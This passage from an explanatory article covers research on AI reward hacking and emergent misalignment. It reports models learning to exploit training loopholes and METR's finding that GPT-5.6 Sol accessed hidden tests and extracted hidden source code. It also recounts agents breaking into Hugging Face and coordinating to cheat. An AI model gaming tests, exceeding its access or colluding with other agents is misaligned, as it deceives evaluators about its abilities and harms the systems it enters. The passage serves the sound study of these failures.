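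The detector also helped to find an unknown loophole. The researchers put the disguised answers into about a quarter of the training problems, and the model learned to cheat on those. They then split the model's answers into two groups by detector score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem number.

In another experiment, the researchers made the loophole harder to use. Instead of giving the answer 12, for example, the hint might say 3 × 3 + 3. The model earned almost the maximum reward after a few training steps when the hint gave the plain answer, but took progressively longer when it required one, two or three steps of arithmetic. This is better evidence for the easy-path explanation than most stories of cheating, because the researchers set the difficulty of the loophole before they saw what the model did.

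But all the models eventually learned to cheat, and their final rewards were similar. The few steps of arithmetic needed to use the loophole were probably still much easier than the original problem. A sharper test would make the loophole increasingly hard to use, until it took more work than solving the problem. If the easy-path explanation is right, the model should then start solving the problem honestly.

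Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loopholes were simpler than real ones. Their score can also mislead when a model reasons longer than it needs to about an easy problem, because an honest answer is then available early too. More fundamentally, the method looks for cheating that takes little effort. A model that had to work hard to cheat would earn its reward late in its reasoning and might look honest, so the detector's success can't show that all cheating is easy.

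### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

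METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

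| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

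Every attempt at several of the longer tasks must have involved some cheating, because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for those tasks. We would expect this under the easy-path explanation, since a shortcut saves the most effort when the honest work is long. But METR did not measure how much work the cheating took, and longer tasks may also contain more loopholes. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

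In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research later found that these agents had coordinated for days to cheat on a test, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Such a long joint effort is hard to call the easiest route.

### From narrow bad advice to broad misbehaviour

A model can also learn a broader rule than its training examples require. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on harmful examples from one narrow subject also behaves badly on others. Researchers first noticed this in models trained to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026),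 Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that this broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to the training task.

If so, the easy-path explanation applies here too, and the two-part code may explain why. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine but good advice about everything else". If all the training examples are about medicine, both rules fit them equally well, so the extra condition only makes the code longer.

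But a language model already gives good advice on most subjects before it learns the rule, so making only its medical answers harmful might take a smaller change than making all its answers harmful. To tell which solution is easier, researchers have to compare them by some measure other than which one ordinary training produces.

Li and colleagues found that the misbehaviour spreads more to some subjects than others. They tested 12 combinations of models and harmful training sets on 822 prompts that could plausibly elicit a harmful answer. Another language model rated how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100.

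They then measured how far each prompt was from the training examples, using the original model's internal activity before the harmful training. This activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The distance was

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average training prompt

The distance is 0 if the two directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The further a prompt was from the training examples, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern was not just due to some prompts leading any model to give worse answers.

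There are reasons to be cautious about the correlation. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the result from each model's best layer, though many other layers showed the pattern. In three of the four harmful training sets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended. Finally, the ratings matched human ratings imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.6.

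The form of the training examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the meaning the same. Models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers less often, with an average reduction of 52.5 per cent. If the models had learned a rule that depended only on whether the content was harmful, the format should not have made so much difference.

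Different training sets also seem to produce different internal changes. Earlier work found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared a similar "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that researchers could strengthen or remove to change how badly a model behaved. Li and colleagues confirmed this for some pairs of datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse.

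These results don't rule out the claim that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. The easier rule may extend well beyond medicine but still apply mainly to requests that resemble the training examples. Li and colleagues also found that instructing an ordinary model to play an evil character did not produce the same decline with distance from the training examples, so the trained models probably hadn't just adopted an evil character that they applied everywhere.
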